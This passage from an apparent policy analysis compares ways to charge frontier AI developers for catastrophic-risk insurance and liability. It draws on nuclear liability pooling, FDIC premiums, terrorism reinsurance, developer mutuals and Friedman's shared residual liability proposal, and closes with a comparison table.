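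Revenue figures come from audited accounts, but a company that includes AI in a larger software package has some freedom to decide how much of the price is for the AI. A developer that gives its model away has no sales to charge. A charge based on customer use would leave out the agents that a company runs internally, which can be among the riskiest. The closest existing example is the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout thinks such funds encourage care less than any other form of insurance and make sense only alongside strict regulation.

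### How nuclear operators pay

US nuclear operators first paid for accident cover according to reactor size, a proxy for risk, and later in equal shares. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government promised to pay up to $500 million of claims beyond what private insurers covered, in return for $30 a year per megawatt of a reactor's heat output. The owner of a 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 a year, however carefully they ran it.

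Today US nuclear operators share equally any accident damage beyond each site's $500 million of private insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each of 95 reactors would owe up to about $158 million after an accident, and a 5 percent surcharge would bring the total available to about $16.3 billion. Operators pay nothing into this shared layer until an accident happens, and then at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

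A reactor's share of the cost doesn't depend on its size, age, location or safety record, or on whether it caused the accident. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident costing the public $10 billion. The private policy would pay $500 million, and operators would pay $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. If the reactor's operator halved the chance of an accident, it would save all the operators a combined $475,000 a year on average, but only $5,000 of that would be its own saving. The operator still has a strong reason to be careful, because a serious accident would probably destroy its reactor. A developer whose stolen model helped to cause a disaster would lack that reason, because it would still have the model.

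The number of reactors also depends on how the rules define one. A plant with four to six small reactors of 120 megawatts each would count as a single reactor and owe at most $165.9 million, including the surcharge. Reactors below 100 megawatts pay nothing into the shared layer, so a plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would owe nothing. Regulators set private cover for such small reactors at between $4.5 million and $74 million, using a formula based on capacity and local population density. Population density is a reasonable guide to how much harm an accident would do, but not to how likely it is. In an AI scheme, a charge per model would similarly require a rule for when a new version counts as a separate model, and a threshold in computing power would reward developers for training just below it.

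The scheme may also collect too little. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster has caused more than $90 billion in public damage. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American reactor operators would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident, and Congress would have to decide whether anyone paid the rest. Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy, while supporters say it guarantees that victims get money quickly.

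### How banks and terrorism insurers pay

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, comes closer to charging for risk. For banks with at least $10 billion in assets, it combines examiners' ratings with measures of how well the bank could survive loan losses or the withdrawal of its funding into a score, then adjusts the score for how much a failure would cost. Under rates that took effect in 2023, large banks pay 2.5 to 42 cents a year per $100 of a base roughly equal to their liabilities. A bank with $100 billion of liabilities would pay about $25 million to $420 million a year.

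The FDIC can test its scores against past bank failures, including more than 400 between 2008 and 2012, but AI insurers have no comparable record. Even with the FDIC's data, more than 90 percent of banks paid no premium from 1996 to 2006, because the law did not let the FDIC charge well-rated banks while its fund was full. The FDIC also uses proxies to divide costs after a failure. When the government protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in 2023, the FDIC set out to recover the extra cost of about $16 billion from other banks, in proportion to their uninsured deposits above $5 billion.

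International rules require the 29 banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold extra capital from shareholders. The surcharge can range from 1 to 3.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and JPMorgan Chase currently has the highest on the international list, at 2.5 percent. Regulators score each bank by giving equal weight to its size, its links to other financial companies, its business abroad, its complexity and how hard it would be to replace. The score measures the damage a failure would cause but not its probability, so a careful bank and a careless one with the same business get the same surcharge. Some banks lower their scores by cutting back the activities that count toward them shortly before the end of the year, when regulators take the measurements. A similar score for AI developers could count the customers and products that depend on each model. It might show whose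 failure would do the most damage, but it could not distinguish a careful developer from a careless one.

Terrorism insurance spreads the cost more widely still. After a very large attack, the US government pays most of the insured losses above a certain level. In many cases it must then recover much or all of the money through surcharges on later commercial insurance premiums, so a bakery could end up paying for an attack on an airport (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). This is defensible for terrorism because policyholders don't cause the attacks, but a similar surcharge after an AI disaster would not make developers more careful.

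Carpenter and colleagues want to copy a different part of the programme for AI. Each year the Treasury describes an imagined attack, and insurers estimate what it would cost. More than 700 insurers may have taken part in 2017, and the whole programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. An AI version would give better estimates of the losses in each scenario, but it would not estimate the scenario's probability, which is more uncertain, or identify the developer most likely to cause it.

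### Conditions of cover

An insurer that can't tell how much a safeguard lowers risk can still refuse to cover any developer that lacks it. Suppose the insurer in the example requires A to adopt B's safeguards. Both developers then add $1 million of expected harm per unit, so the insurer can accurately charge both that amount. Each uses 80 units, and the total expected harm is $160 million, the same as when the insurer could price each developer separately.

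This works only if the insurer chooses a safeguard that matters and can check that it is in place. If it required a useless measure costing $30 million, A would spend the money and the expected harm would stay at $210 million. CSIS reports that AI insurers can't see whether customers have the controls they claim, and that cyber insurance matured without solving this problem. Trout is more optimistic. He says that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously and now agree on a few controls that every customer should have. An AI insurer could similarly test a model's refusals from outside, but it could not learn that way how many employees can copy the weights.

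Developers have no reason to exceed the insurer's conditions, so it matters how demanding those conditions are. Trout argues that an insurer with a monopoly may not want to raise them, because courts often judge negligence against an industry's usual practice. Such an insurer gains by bringing the worst companies up to that standard, but raising the standard itself would make its other customers easier to sue. Trout prefers strict liability partly because it removes this disincentive.

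The insurer can also offer a lower price to any developer that accepts close monitoring, so that developers sort themselves by risk. Trout cites a study of American motorists in which safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and became 30 percent safer once they did. With only a few developers, an insurer would learn something from each refusal, although a careful company might refuse for fear of leaks.

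### A mutual owned by the developers

Developers could insure one another through a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. One reason to do this is that the people who know most about AI risk work for the developers. Engineers from the developers could work for the mutual temporarily, as happens in the nuclear industry. Trout reports that scholars generally find mutuals better at preventing losses than insurers owned by outside investors, because members benefit directly from each other's safety and can put pressure on careless members.

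In nuclear power, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout recounts that after one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

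However, the nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. The NRC requires operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of cover per site for cleaning up their own property after an accident, and this mutual is the only provider. The mutual does not insure harm to the public, which is the main concern with AI. When the industry set up the institute after the Three Mile Island accident, most operators sold electricity in their own regions and hardly competed, whereas AI developers would have to open their records to competitors eager to learn their secrets.

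A mutual with very few members would also build up money slowly. If five developers each paid $40 million a year, it would need ten years to collect $2 billion, enough to pay one full claim at the limit Trout proposes. Until then, members would have to provide capital up front or promise to pay after a loss. If they split a $2 billion loss equally, each would owe $400 million, regardless of which one caused it.

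The mutual's members could charge each other according to risk, but a majority might choose a formula that favoured its own companies. Trout notes that no single member would control the board and that the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude an AI company. He expects his fallback, a compulsory pool of insurers, to charge more than the mutual and do less to prevent losses.

### Making rivals pay what one developer cannot

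*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) also proposes making developers liable for each other's damages, but without requiring them to form an insurer. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, in which insurance companies cover the unpaid claims of a failed insurer.

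Friedman would estimate riskiness with a formula based on computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and its revenue from AI. A shorter version, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, mentions only computing power and revenue. Friedman compares the formula to the FDIC's and says that safer companies would owe less. But the FDIC's formula includes examiners' ratings and measures of financial strength, while all of Friedman's inputs measure size, so a developer that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe as much as before.

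The stronger part of his argument concerns the companies' interest in each other's safety. Suppose that A can pay only $8 billion of a $20 billion loss, and that the formula divides the other $12 billion into $9 billion for B and $3 billion for C. A safety measure that halves A's 1 percent chance of causing the loss prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, which the three developers now share:

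| $ million a year saved if A halves its own fault | A | B | C | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone is liable | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Shared residual liability | 40 | 45 | 15 | 0 |

If the measure costs $70 million, A will not pay for it alone, but B could offer A $35 million towards it and both would gain. Friedman expects developers to respond like this, by sharing safety tools, agreeing on practices or paying for outside audits of each other. They know more than regulators do and would not need one to choose the measures for them. But B must notice that A is careless and be able to change A's behaviour. B can test A's public models, but it can't see how A protects its weights or uses unreleased models. B might also prefer to let A fail, if A's customers were worth more to B than the $9 billion.

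One objection is moral hazard, since A's competitors would pay for part of its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that they would pay only after A had run out of money, so A would have as much to lose as it does now. He considers having them pay earlier in some cases, because bankruptcy could stop valuable safety work or put A's technology in worse hands. If they started paying once damages passed $5 billion, halving its risk would save A only $25 million a year instead of $40 million. Treating these payments as loans to A would restore some of its incentive to reduce risk. Friedman also argues that rivals would watch A more closely if they expected it to become reckless, but that helps only if they can restrain it.

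Developers that cooperate on safety might also agree on prices, or on standards that new companies can't afford. Friedman thinks courts would accept genuine safety agreements under existing competition law, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. This exemption would be hard to write, because an agreement to delay risky releases also protects everybody's existing products from competition. Shared liability would also give all three developers a reason to keep incidents quiet and fight victims in court, because every successful claim against A could cost B and C money. Friedman acknowledges that his plan has little effect if courts rarely find developers liable, but the plan itself could make such findings rarer.

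Developers outside the jurisdiction are another problem. Suppose a foreign company, D, caused the $20 billion loss. If the law made A, B and C pay what D could not, they would be insuring a company they had no power to inspect. If it didn't, the victims would go unpaid. In either case D would pay nothing towards losses the others caused, whereas in the example B's expected cost for A's faults alone was $90 million a year. The charge could therefore move business to a developer that nobody was watching. A domestic company might also escape the charge by staying just below the size at which it would count as a frontier developer.

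### Comparing the options

| | Data needed | Effect on care | Effect on activity | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | List of developers, total risk | Very weak | Weak, but discourages newcomers | High, by splitting or merging companies |
| Computing power | Chip use, efficiency of methods | None | Strong while it tracks risk | Moderate, by training abroad or hiding efficient methods |
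| Revenue or customer use | Accounts, billing records | None | Strong for sales, none for internal use | Moderate, by bundling products |
| Conditions of cover | Which safeguards work, proof that they are in place | Strong up to the required level | None, unless the insurer refuses cover | High with questionnaires, lower with inspections |
| Mutual insurer | Members' private records | Potentially strong, through inspections | Depends on how members set premiums | High if members agree to underprice |
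| Shared residual liability | Court findings, a formula for shares | Strong only if rivals can see and act | Moderate, because the formula uses size | High, through joint resistance to claims |

An insurer or government can combine these options because they apply to different parts of a loss. Friedman notes that insurance would raise the point at which other developers start to pay. Suppose A causes a $20 billion loss. An ordinary insurer, which requires certain safeguards and charges by use, pays the first $500 million. A mutual pays the next $1.5 billion, and A pays $8 billion from its own funds. Under the earlier formula, B then owes $7.5 billion and C owes $2.5 billion.

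B and C could not cover a $200 billion loss in this way. Trout would cap developers' liability well above what they could pay themselves, but he doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make them more careful and expects it would only reduce how much they do. The government would have to cover losses beyond the cap or leave victims unpaid. It could charge developers in advance for that protection, using Trout's survey-based fee if the survey proved reliable and otherwise basing the fee on effective computing power.
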